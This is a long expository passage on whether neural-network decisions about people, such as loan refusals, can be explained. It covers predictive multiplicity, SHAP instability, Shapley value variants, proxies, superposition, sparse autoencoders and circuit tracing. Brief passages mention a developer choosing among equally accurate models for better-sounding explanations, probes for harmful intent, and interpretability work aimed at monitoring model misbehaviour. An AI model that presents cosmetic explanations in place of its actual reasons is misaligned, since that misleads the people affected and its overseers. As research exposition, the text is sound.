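Models A and B give her the same score for different reasons, while model C approves her loan. Her income and debt count equally against her under model A, but nearly the whole gap comes from her income under model B. Each set of attributions is correct for its own model.

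Models with such different formulas can be equally accurate in two ways. They may give almost the same scores to the people in the data. Models A and B agree exactly about anyone whose income plus twice their debt comes to 50, which includes both the applicant and the reference person. If most past borrowers are close to that total, we cannot tell from their records which formula is better. Or the models may make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. If model C is wrong about 12% of past borrowers and model A is wrong about a different 12%, their accuracy is the same.

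### How often runs disagree

Researchers call the set of models that perform almost equally well on a task the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Formally, it contains every model f with

L(f) ≤ L* + ε

where L(f) is the model's error on data kept out of training, L* is the error of the best model and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a best model that is wrong about 10% of people, the set contains every model that is wrong about at most 11%. Nobody can list all such networks, so researchers train a pool of them and keep those that qualify.

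Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the set decide differently about the same person. It has two common measures. Ambiguity is the share of people about whom at least two models in the set disagree. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the bank replaced its model with another model in the set. Suppose the bank uses model A for ten applicants, model B decides differently about one of them, and model C decides differently about two others. The ambiguity is 30%, because three people's results depend on the model. The discrepancy is 20%, because switching to model C would change two decisions, while switching to model B would change only one.

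Apicella and colleagues tested which kind of chance matters most. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, covering spoken letters, handwritten digits, waveforms, photos of clothing and photos of objects. In one pool only the starting weights varied, in another only the order of the batches, in a third only the dropout, and in a fourth all three. They repeated this for four batch sizes and used tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

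On the object photos, where the networks were about 86% accurate, ambiguity (the share of cases in which at least two of the nearly equally accurate networks gave different answers) reached about 50%. On the clothing photos it was typically below 20%. For the three datasets without photos, the starting weights mattered most. Varying them spread out the networks' accuracy more, so fewer networks fell within the tolerance, but those that did disagreed more. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how often an individual's result would change.

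These figures do not carry over to lending. The tasks had between three and 26 possible answers, which leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between approval and refusal. Ambiguity is also a severe measure, since a person whom 99 networks would approve and one would refuse counts as ambiguous, although two networks picked at random from the 100 would disagree about her only 2% of the time. The measure loses its meaning if the set of models is widened without limit, because *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that it is often trivial to build a model that is nearly identical to another except for one individual. The models that matter to the applicant are those that the bank's own procedure could have produced.

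Lockfisch and colleagues came closer to this with medical images. For each combination of five datasets and four network designs, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for one on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound task had only two possible answers, so networks can disagree this often even on yes-or-no decisions. But the ultrasound dataset had only 546 training images and 156 test images. With so few test images, networks whose measured accuracy differed by as much as 16% were still statistically indistinguishable. A small lender may likewise find its models "equally accurate" only because it has too few past borrowers to tell them apart.

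Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, provided that their probabilities are realistic on average. By this rough estimate, if a bank's network misclassified 10% of applicants, a second training run would decide differently about one applicant in ten. In both studies, the disagreements were concentrated in cases whose answers changed often, while many other cases got the same answer from every network.

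Researchers disagree about whether better networks would solve the problem. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that engineers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which react more strongly to random choices, so disagreement can rise along with accuracy. Lockfisch and colleagues found the opposite when a larger network was also clearly more accurate. On breast ultrasound, a network with nearly four times as many weights raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 runs agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. Where the larger network was hardly more accurate, overall agreement hardly changed, although the runs disagreed on different images. Greater accuracy therefore helps, but no lender can predict repayment perfectly from a credit file. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that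 some multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite.

A different score also does not always lead to a different decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report an experiment run during an admissions round at a selective American university. Two models ranked 19,545 applications from 1 to 10, and admissions officers saw the rank from one of them, chosen at random. The models were about equally accurate but gave different ranks to 73.2% of applicants. Showing officers the higher of the two ranks raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

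The models were decision trees trained on different years of data, so their disagreement did not come from random seeds, but the officers' reaction probably did not depend on the source of the disagreement. The finding offers limited reassurance because only about 4% of the applicants with differing ranks got in, so the increase of about one percentage point that the margin of error allows would raise their chances by a quarter. The officers also read essays and recommendations, and no rank admitted or rejected anyone by itself. Where a lender refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, as in the SCHUFA case, the score effectively determines the decision.

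### When the model stays the same and the reasons change

SHAP programs usually estimate their attributions from a random sample, so two runs can give different explanations of the same decision by the same model. This is called explanation multiplicity, a term that in its broader sense also covers differences that arise from repeating the whole procedure, including training. Hwang and colleagues separated the two sources of variation in tests of five kinds of model on four datasets, two of which concern credit. They first kept the trained model fixed and changed the seed that picks the reference people, then kept the explainer's settings fixed and changed the training seed.

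The 9,000 people mentioned earlier come from one of these, a public dataset called Give Me Some Credit. Hwang and colleagues explained a neural network's result for each person five times, drawing new reference people each time but keeping the model and its predictions the same. The most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairwise comparisons between runs. For about two thirds of the people, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. On the much smaller German Credit dataset, with 988 applicants, the top feature differed in only 4.4% of comparisons. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did on this dataset, but rerunning the explainer changed them more on the two large datasets.

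The attributions moved very little between runs, but their order changed because several were nearly equal. The toy applicant is an extreme case because her income and her debt each have an attribution of −0.10 under model A. Her income becomes the main reason if the sampled reference people happen to earn slightly more, and her debt does if they happen to owe slightly less. This is harmless if the bank tells her both numbers, but if it sends an American notice with a short list of reasons and no numbers, chance can decide which reasons are listed.

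The reasons given for a prediction can vary between runs even when the network is highly confident in it. The network trained on German Credit gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, her number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh among the reasons, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. Her case was unusual, since for the median applicant in that dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

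Unlike the chance in training, most of the chance in the explanation can be removed with more computing. With only ten features, Hwang and colleagues' program could run all 1,024 mixtures, so the variation on Give Me Some Credit came from the choice of reference people. With 1,600 reference people instead of 100, the top three features differed in 19% of comparisons, down from 49%. Using all 36,000 people from the training data would remove this variation but take 360 times as many calculations as using 100. At the speed of the original experiment, one explanation would take about an hour instead of ten seconds. A bank could do that for someone who contests a refusal, though perhaps not for every letter.

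A bank can get the same answer every time with less computation, but this does not make the answer better. It can always use the same seed, which hides the variation. Or it can replace the population with 100 artificial people, each representing a cluster of similar people. Hwang and colleagues found that this replacement made the runs agree closely. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those calculated with the full population in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

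Retraining can change the reasons for a decision without changing the decision, as it does for the applicant under models A and B. Apicella and colleagues looked for this in pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input. They used four attribution techniques and measured how many of the most important features the two networks shared. On the datasets without photos, networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer of these features than networks that differed only in dropout or batch order. Low overlap suggests that the networks used different evidence to reach the same answer, but it does not prove this, since the attributions may be unfaithful.

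Black and colleagues describe a more troubling case from earlier research, in which two credit models made identical predictions on every point, but the explanations attributed one model's predictions to gender and the other's to income and tax payments. This difference did not arise by chance in training, and it shows that a developer could look for a model whose reasons sound better while keeping every decision the same.

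### Recourse when the model changes

Suppose the bank uses model A to refuse the applicant and tells her that it would have approved her with a debt of 5,000 euros. She spends a year paying off half her debt. In the meantime the bank has retrained its model, and the new one, model B, gives her a score of 0.42, so the bank refuses her again. Under model B, paying off all her debt would have raised her score only to 0.44, which is still too low. The quickest way to get approved would have been to earn about 5,600 euros more.

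The first letter was true when the bank sent it, but it failed as advice, through no fault of the applicant, because the model it described no longer existed. Retraining with a new seed is enough to cause this, even if the borrowers' circumstances and the economy stay the same. In practice, banks usually retrain on newer records, which adds another source of change.

Counterfactual explanations are especially exposed to this problem because the search for the smallest change stops at the threshold. After the suggested change, model A would give her exactly 0.50, and any new model that scored her even slightly lower would refuse her. The bank could aim for a higher score, such as 0.55, but she would then have to reduce her debt by more than model A required. Even a larger margin might not help, since no reduction in debt is enough under model B.

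The bank would do better to test the advice on several retrained models before sending it. An income of 40,000 euros gets her the loan under all three models, while a debt of 5,000 euros works only under A and C. This check does not cover a model trained on next year's data. Only a promise could protect her from that, such as the bank agreeing to approve her within a year if she meets the condition in its letter. The bank would then bear the risk that the new model's refusal was correct.

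Chance can also help. Black and colleagues suggest that if several equally accurate models are available, developers can choose one that depends more on things people can change. But a model that makes recourse easier for most applicants may make it harder for some, and one of them could ask why the bank had not chosen another model.

### The deployed model is a fixed function

One can object that most of this has nothing to do with explaining the decision. The bank used model A, which gives the applicant 0.40 every time. Models B and C played no part in her refusal. A statute means the same whether it passed parliament by one vote or unanimously, and a judge can explain a ruling under it without discussing the vote.

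If she wants to know why this model gave her 0.40, the objection is correct, because the answer depends only on model A. SHAP's results vary randomly, but they are estimates of a single correct answer once the lender has fixed the reference. The European legal duty to explain mostly concerns this question too, since the Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied".

But she may want to know why the bank uses a rule in which debt counts double. The engineers can give reasons for their choice of data, inputs and target accuracy, but models A, B and C share all of these. Model A differs from model B because of the seed, and nobody had a reason to prefer one seed to another. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) places the arbitrariness in the selection of the model. Model A applies its formula consistently to everyone, but the choice of that formula over others that were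 just as good was arbitrary.

She may also be asking whether the bank was right to refuse her. The bank's best evidence is that its model predicts repayment well, but model C predicts it equally well and approves her, so the same evidence would have supported the opposite decision. Black and colleagues call this a loss of justifiability. As long as people assumed that one model was the most accurate, its accuracy was a reason to use it and accept its results. Accuracy doesn't explain why the bank should judge her by this model when many others are equally accurate.

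Disagreement between good models does not show that the refusal was wrong. It may simply mean that the data cannot settle her case, and a bank that lends to some people and not to others has to draw the line somewhere. The law does not usually require more, either. As Black and colleagues read the statutes, American lenders must justify how they make decisions only when they face a charge of disparate impact, and otherwise just have to explain the individual decision. The CFPB has since dropped disparate impact from its rules. Germany's § 37a does require evidence that the inputs are relevant, but models A, B and C use the same two inputs, so that evidence would not favour one over another.

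### Does an arbitrary refusal wrong anyone?

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrariness is a moral concern at scale, not in itself. An isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. Human decision-makers each have their own criteria, and Creel and Hellman note in the 2021 conference version that some of these are good, some bad and some arbitrary. A single system can replace thousands of these people. If many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, an arbitrary feature can shut a person out of a broad range of opportunities.

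On this view, the toy applicant has little to complain about as long as another bank uses something like model C. Multiplicity even helps her, because lenders that train separately will make different mistakes. Black and colleagues report a related argument by the legal scholar Pauline Kim that nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen over an equally accurate one.

Black and colleagues accept that variety among lenders is valuable but do not think it excuses the individual lender. They read the American credit statutes as protecting borrowers from capricious decisions, whether or not those borrowers can go elsewhere. They also cite a study of 500,000 credit files, in which the scores from the three large credit bureaus differed by at least 50 points for 29% of consumers. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as a sign that many of the assessments were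 arbitrary. Black and colleagues think that if the bureaus have similar data and the same aim, much of the difference probably comes from predictive multiplicity. By Creel and Hellman's reasoning, the same figures would be reassuring, since a borrower with a bad score at one bureau may have a good one at another.

Whether chance is acceptable in a decision depends largely on whether the person affected has an alternative. A person who needs a phone contract can often try another provider. Someone who applies for a public benefit cannot, and a borrower has less choice if all the lenders buy the same score. In the last two cases, even Creel and Hellman's argument counts against letting a random seed determine the result.

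Black and colleagues also distinguish an arbitrary choice, which someone makes without thinking or even noticing, from a random one, which someone deliberately leaves to chance. They would accept a bank that knew of models A, B and C, drew lots among them and recorded why. The result for the applicant would be the same as if an engineer had chosen a seed without thinking, but the deliberate procedure leaves a record that somebody looked at the alternatives, which she or a regulator can examine.

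### Averaging, abstaining and disclosing

Black and colleagues would have developers narrow the candidate models before drawing lots, using a "meta-rule", a written and justified list of what an acceptable model must do besides being accurate. Their example for a lender requires more than 95% accuracy, the use of recent banking activity only, and nearly equal success in recognising good borrowers across demographic groups. This would help the bank explain why it uses the model it does. However, several models will usually still meet the requirements, and they may produce different decisions for the same applicant.

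The bank could then combine them. In a majority vote, models A and B outvote model C and she is refused. If the bank averages the three formulas instead, it gets

score = 0.01 × income − 0.012 × debt + 0.26

which gives her 0.44. This is again a refusal, with −0.10 attributed to income and −0.06 to debt compared with the reference person. Three models are too few to remove the chance, since another three runs might have included two like model C. With dozens of them the result depends much less on any one seed, and Black and colleagues report that majority votes also make the explanations more stable.

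To combine models, the bank has to train, store and run all of them, which makes slow techniques such as SHAP even slower. The averaged attributions can also hide disagreement between the models about the reasons. And if every lender uses a majority vote over similar models, they will all refuse the same people. Black and colleagues would therefore rather have each private lender pick its own model at random, but they recommend majority votes for governments, which have a special duty of consistency.

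Another option is to make no automatic decision where the models disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten networks that gave an answer only when all members agreed, and otherwise left the case to an expert. The answers they gave were more often correct. Two separate groups also agreed more often than two single networks, with a few exceptions on the small ultrasound dataset. Larger groups leave more cases undecided. The toy applicant's case would go to a loan officer, who costs money and may be less consistent than any of the models. Agreement also does not prove that an answer is correct. On chest X-rays, all the networks made some of the same mistakes, which a vote among them could not have revealed.

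The bank could also decide as before and disclose the disagreement. Apicella and colleagues advise against presenting a single unqualified prediction or explanation when good models differ widely, and suggest reporting how often each feature is among the most important. Hwang and colleagues propose giving the range of each feature's rank over repeated runs. The bank might tell an applicant that two of its three models would have refused her, and that they differed over how much her debt mattered. She would then know not to rely only on paying it off. She would also have an argument for contesting the refusal, so a bank has little reason to volunteer this information.

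No American or European rule described earlier expressly requires such a disclosure. The German § 37a comes closest, because it entitles people to learn how informative their particular score is. A score on which a hundred equally good models agree is more informative than one that a third of them would have put on the other side of the threshold. But a scoring company could reply that the statute covers only the score it actually created, and the wording does not clearly settle the point.

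## Entangled features: inputs that cannot be separated and neurons that mean several things

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that a network's features are so entangled that no part of the network corresponds to a reason. "Entangled" can mean three things here. Inputs are correlated when they rise and fall together among the bank's borrowers. They interact when the effect of one on the score depends on the value of another. Internal features overlap when the network stores several of them in the same neurons. Correlation depends on the borrowers, interaction on the formula, and overlap on how the network stores what it has learned, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

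### Inputs that act together

A hypothetical model D gives a score of 0.40 to people who earn 30 or less and owe 10 or more, and 0.60 to everyone else.

| Income, debt | Model A | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 5 (the reference person) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 30, 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 40, 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 30, 10 (the applicant) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A Shapley calculation switches in the applicant's values one at a time. In model D, the first switch changes nothing, whichever feature it is, and the second lowers the score by 0.20. Income comes second in one order and debt in the other, so each gets an average of −0.10. Each also gets −0.10 in model A, because switching it in lowers the score by 0.10 in either order.

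An income of 40 would raise her score to 0.50 under model A and to 0.60 under model D, but a reader who saw only these two numbers would expect 0.50 in both cases. Under model D, a debt of 5 would also raise her score to 0.60, because either change alone restores the full 0.20. No fact determines how much of that 0.20 belongs to income. Shapley values split it equally because their rules treat the two features alike.

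With a threshold of 0.5, however, both models approve the first three people in the table and refuse only the applicant. Model A's inputs interact in the decision, though not in the score, because low income and high debt lead to a refusal only together. So even a lender with the simplest scorecard makes decisions that no one can divide cleanly among the inputs.

The bank can detect an interaction by taking the effect of changing both features and subtracting the effects of changing each one alone. For model D this gives −0.20 − 0 − 0 = −0.20, so the whole effect is joint. For model A it gives −0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0, so there is no joint effect. In a letter based on model D, the bank could then say that it refused her because of the combination, and that changing either part would have been enough. With twenty inputs, though, the bank would have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to check.

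### Inputs that rise and fall together

Now suppose that nearly all of the bank's borrowers earn 40 and owe 5, and that the few who earn 30 all owe 10. The bank uses model E, which ignores income:

score = 0.80 − 0.04 × debt

The reference person again gets 0.60 and the applicant 0.40. Whether any of this difference is attributed to her income depends on how the program fills in the values it has not yet taken from her. For interventional Shapley values, it fills them in from the reference person, even if the combination is unrealistic. For conditional Shapley values, it fills them in from people who share the applicant's known values. Everyone who earns 30 owes 10, so once the conditional method uses her income of 30, it also uses a debt of 10.

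| Values taken from the applicant | Score, interventional | Score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Income | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Debt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Income's Shapley value** | 0 | −0.10 |
| **Debt's Shapley value** | −0.20 | −0.10 |

(In the conditional column, the 0.60 is the average over all borrowers, which is very slightly lower.)

The conditional values attribute half the gap to income, although model E does not use it. They would be the same for models A and D, because conditional values depend only on the scores of people who exist, and all three models give these people the same scores. The same explanation therefore fits a model that adds two effects, one that responds only to a combination of inputs and one that ignores an input. Interventional values at least distinguish model E from the other two.

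Researchers have argued for years about whether to use interventional or conditional Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose, because conditional values conflate association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who had risk management in mind, prefer conditional values because interventional ones depend on the model's output for combinations of inputs that never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this problem with an example of two correlated inputs, in which many of the test points lie far outside the training data and the model has to extrapolate.

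Models A and B differ only in their random seed, and they agree on the score of every current borrower. Yet interventional values split the gap equally for model A and put nearly all of it on income for model B. The whole difference comes from how the models score people who are not in the records. Those scores depend on the seed because the data did not determine them, so the attributions partly describe an accident of training.

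An unusual combination of inputs may still be the one that matters to the applicant. If she earns 30 and owes 5, the records contain no one like her. But if a clerk typed 10 by mistake, the bank has to run its model on her real figures to find out whether she was refused the loan because of the error.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) proposes that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the purpose. Applicants want to know why the model made its prediction, and interventional values were the better guide to changing that prediction. In an experiment on gene activity, where the aim was scientific discovery, conditional values found more of the features that truly mattered. The model in that experiment was sparse, so it tended to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. Conditional values give some credit to the dropped inputs.

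This seems right for a refusal letter, and it fits the American and EU rules, since both concern what the lender actually used. A letter based on conditional values could cite the applicant's low income as the reason model E refused her, which would be as false as the letter that cited her employment history.

There are also ways to avoid the choice. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the interventional approach but restricts it to realistic combinations. When inputs are perfectly correlated, as they are here, there are no realistic mixtures to test. Alternatively, the bank can attribute −0.20 to income and debt as a pair. This is correct for all three models and by both methods, but it tells the applicant less.

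### Postcodes and other proxies

A proxy is an input that carries information about something else. The best-known example is a postcode that indicates ethnic origin. Redlining, the American practice of refusing loans in neighbourhoods where many Black people lived, used location as a proxy for race.

Suppose half of a bank's customers live in one district and half belong to an ethnic minority. The district is home to 90% of the minority customers but only 10% of the others. The model scores people in the district at 0.40 and everyone else at 0.60, so the average is 0.50 and a minority customer from the district scores 0.10 below it. If an auditor treats ethnic origin as a second input, which the model ignores, interventional values attribute −0.10 to the postcode and nothing to ethnic origin. The average score among minority customers is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.42, so conditional values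 attribute −0.04 to ethnic origin and −0.06 to the postcode.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* uses an example with the same structure to argue that conditional values can mislead, because they give credit to an input that has no effect on the output. Someone investigating redlining would see giving that credit as an advantage. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls this disagreement the "indirect influence" debate and cites Adler and colleagues, who want a measure of influence to pick up features that the model could reconstruct from its other inputs.

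However, the −0.04 does not prove discrimination. Ethnic origin would also receive a negative conditional value if the model used only debt and minority customers owed more on average. In that case the bank might have a good justification, but a Shapley value does not show whether an input is a good predictor or a pretext. The calculation also requires data on ethnic origin, which the bank may not have, and a model of how all the inputs are related, which could be wrong.

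A lender could use interventional values in its letters and conditional values in its audits. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computed both in a fairness audit of four prediction tasks based on US census data. Banning a proxy, as Germany's § 37a does with addresses, does not remove the problem, because several permitted inputs can together reveal much of what an address would. The applicant will rarely learn this from her own letter, because detecting it requires comparing many people.

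### More features than neurons

A single pixel or a fragment of a word usually means nothing to an applicant, unlike income or debt. If an employer's network reads CVs, an explanation may have to refer to internal features that the network has learned to recognise, such as a gap in employment. Networks often use a distributed representation, in which a feature is a pattern across several neurons rather than a single neuron, and each neuron belongs to several patterns, which makes explanation harder. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic.

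One proposed cause is superposition. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper by the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe it as a network having to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and therefore smearing each concept across many of them. Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Their activations are the coordinates of a point on a flat sheet, and each feature is a direction on that sheet. Only two directions can be at right angles, but three fit at 120 degrees to one another:

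- employment gap: (1, 0)
- career change: (−0.5, 0.87)
- foreign degree: (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is active, the network adds the feature's two numbers to the two neurons' activations, which can be negative in this example. Later layers read a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the feature's number for that neuron and adding the results.

| Active in the CV | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Gap reads as | Career change reads as | Foreign degree reads as |
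|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Career change | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gap and career change | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, each of the others reads as −0.5, but the common rule of setting negative totals to zero removes this interference. When two are active, both read at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons, far more directions can be almost at right angles to each other, so any two features interfere much less.

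An activation of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean a career change or a foreign degree, so that neuron alone doesn't show which feature is present. The two neurons together do. As long as few features are active at once, superposition preserves the information about them, even though it can't be read from one neuron at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the features are directions, one can try to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features out of a very long list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write its first half as

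f = g(W(x − b) + c)

Here x is the list of neuron activations, f is the much longer list of feature strengths, W, b and c are numbers set during training, and g is a rule that sets most strengths to zero. The second half turns f back into activations. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately while using few features. In the CV example, it should learn the three directions and turn the activations (1, 0) into the strengths (1, 0, 0). Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they name them afterwards by examining which texts activate them.

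Many features found in this way match concepts that people recognise, but it is less certain that they are the features the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong features.

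The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the learned features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

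*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this instability look less damaging. In its tests, the features that reappeared under different seeds carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the output, while each unstable feature had little effect. Groups of the unstable features still covered the same region of the activation space from one seed to the next, but divided it up differently. A claim about the region might therefore hold under a new seed even if a claim about a single feature did not.

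In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether autoencoders were useful in practice for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple weighted sums of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined whether autoencoders could find misleading correlations that a model has picked up, a use closer to decisions about people. Autoencoders looked promising at first, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

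One drawback of a probe for an applicant is that it can detect only what someone has thought of and labelled. An employer could train one to detect whether its network represents a candidate's sex, but that probe would not reveal an unexpected feature. It would also show only that the information is present in the activations, not whether the network uses it.

### Tracing one output

Attribution graphs go further and try to show how internal features combined to produce one particular output. Ameisen and colleagues developed them for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The method has several steps:

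1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates what the model's layers of neurons compute, using features of which only a few are active at a time.
2. They put the transcoder in place of those neurons. The result is a replacement model.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes". They also hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. The replacement now gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
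4. They draw a graph in which each link is the strength of one feature multiplied by its weight on the next.
5. They remove the links and features that matter least, group similar features by hand, and test the result by suppressing features in the original model.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", an 18-layer test model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph had two main paths, one from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that favour naming any sport, and one from Michael Jordan's name to features related to basketball. Suppressing either path greatly weakened the answer but had less effect on the other path. In another test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, with the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9.

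These explanations are more informative than a list of influential words, and the experiments give some reason to believe them, but the overall figures give less support. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of varied prompts. The test was harder than average because it left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence. Adding back the errors makes the outputs match on a given prompt but does not guarantee that the mechanism matches. When the researchers changed a feature in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

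Sometimes the graph leaves out what a person would want to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked answer B, 1945, when a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended. The graph showed features that respond to a correct answer labelled B, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. In the graph for a disguised request to write malicious software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the researchers could not trace why the model was inclined to refuse. A job applicant who received a graph like this would learn that the network had marked her CV as unsuitable, but not why.

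Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that lets anyone with the necessary skills try the method on models with public weights, with the caveat that the graphs only "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. But both large research teams have since moved away from the goal of reverse-engineering a whole network. Google DeepMind's team described this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that can help with safety soon, such as monitoring models and investigating particular cases of misbehaviour. Investigating one such case is similar in kind to explaining a bank's refusal, though the investigators work inside the company that built the model and have far more time than a bank has to write a refusal letter.

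### Neurons may be more readable than researchers thought

While autoencoders ran into difficulties, some researchers went back to studying individual neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost completely account for how the model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Earlier researchers had needed many more neurons, partly because they measured the output of a whole layer, where the individual contributions are already mixed.

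In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job. Cammarata admits that this figure depends on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to steam engines could count as having one job or two.

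Cammarata's colleagues followed with measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined. Using a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron contributes the name John in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and a question about the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about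 1% of the time or less.

Others are not convinced that this makes networks easy to read. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, though these are a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suspects that superposition occurs in the shared channel through which layers pass information to one another, not in the neurons.

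These findings weaken the third premise as originally stated. It may often be possible to describe what a neuron in a language model does, even if it responds to different kinds of input. Explanation is still difficult because hardly any output depends on only one neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons were recognisably related to the fact. Someone who asked why a model produced an output would get a long list of small contributions, each fairly easy to understand.

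### Several mechanisms for one answer

Even when a group of neurons demonstrably changes the output, other groups may change it too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks so small that it could list every candidate explanation and check each against the usual tests. It found more than one acceptable explanation at every stage, both for which algorithm a network runs and for where in the network the algorithm is located.

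In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked the same question about ordinary language models. The study started from a Goodfire demonstration in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". The riddle takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz tested three smaller models on two-step questions like this one. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they have when the model answers only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while using 12 random neurons never did.

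Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, 4 of the 12 neurons were enough in one model, 7 in another and 8 in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. It would then be true to say that either subset caused the answer, just as either a higher income or a lower debt would have got the applicant her loan.

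Separate subsets of this kind were more common when the model's margin between the two answers was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was larger (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this is only a hint. If something similar held for decisions about people, borderline applicants would have the largest number of equally good explanations.

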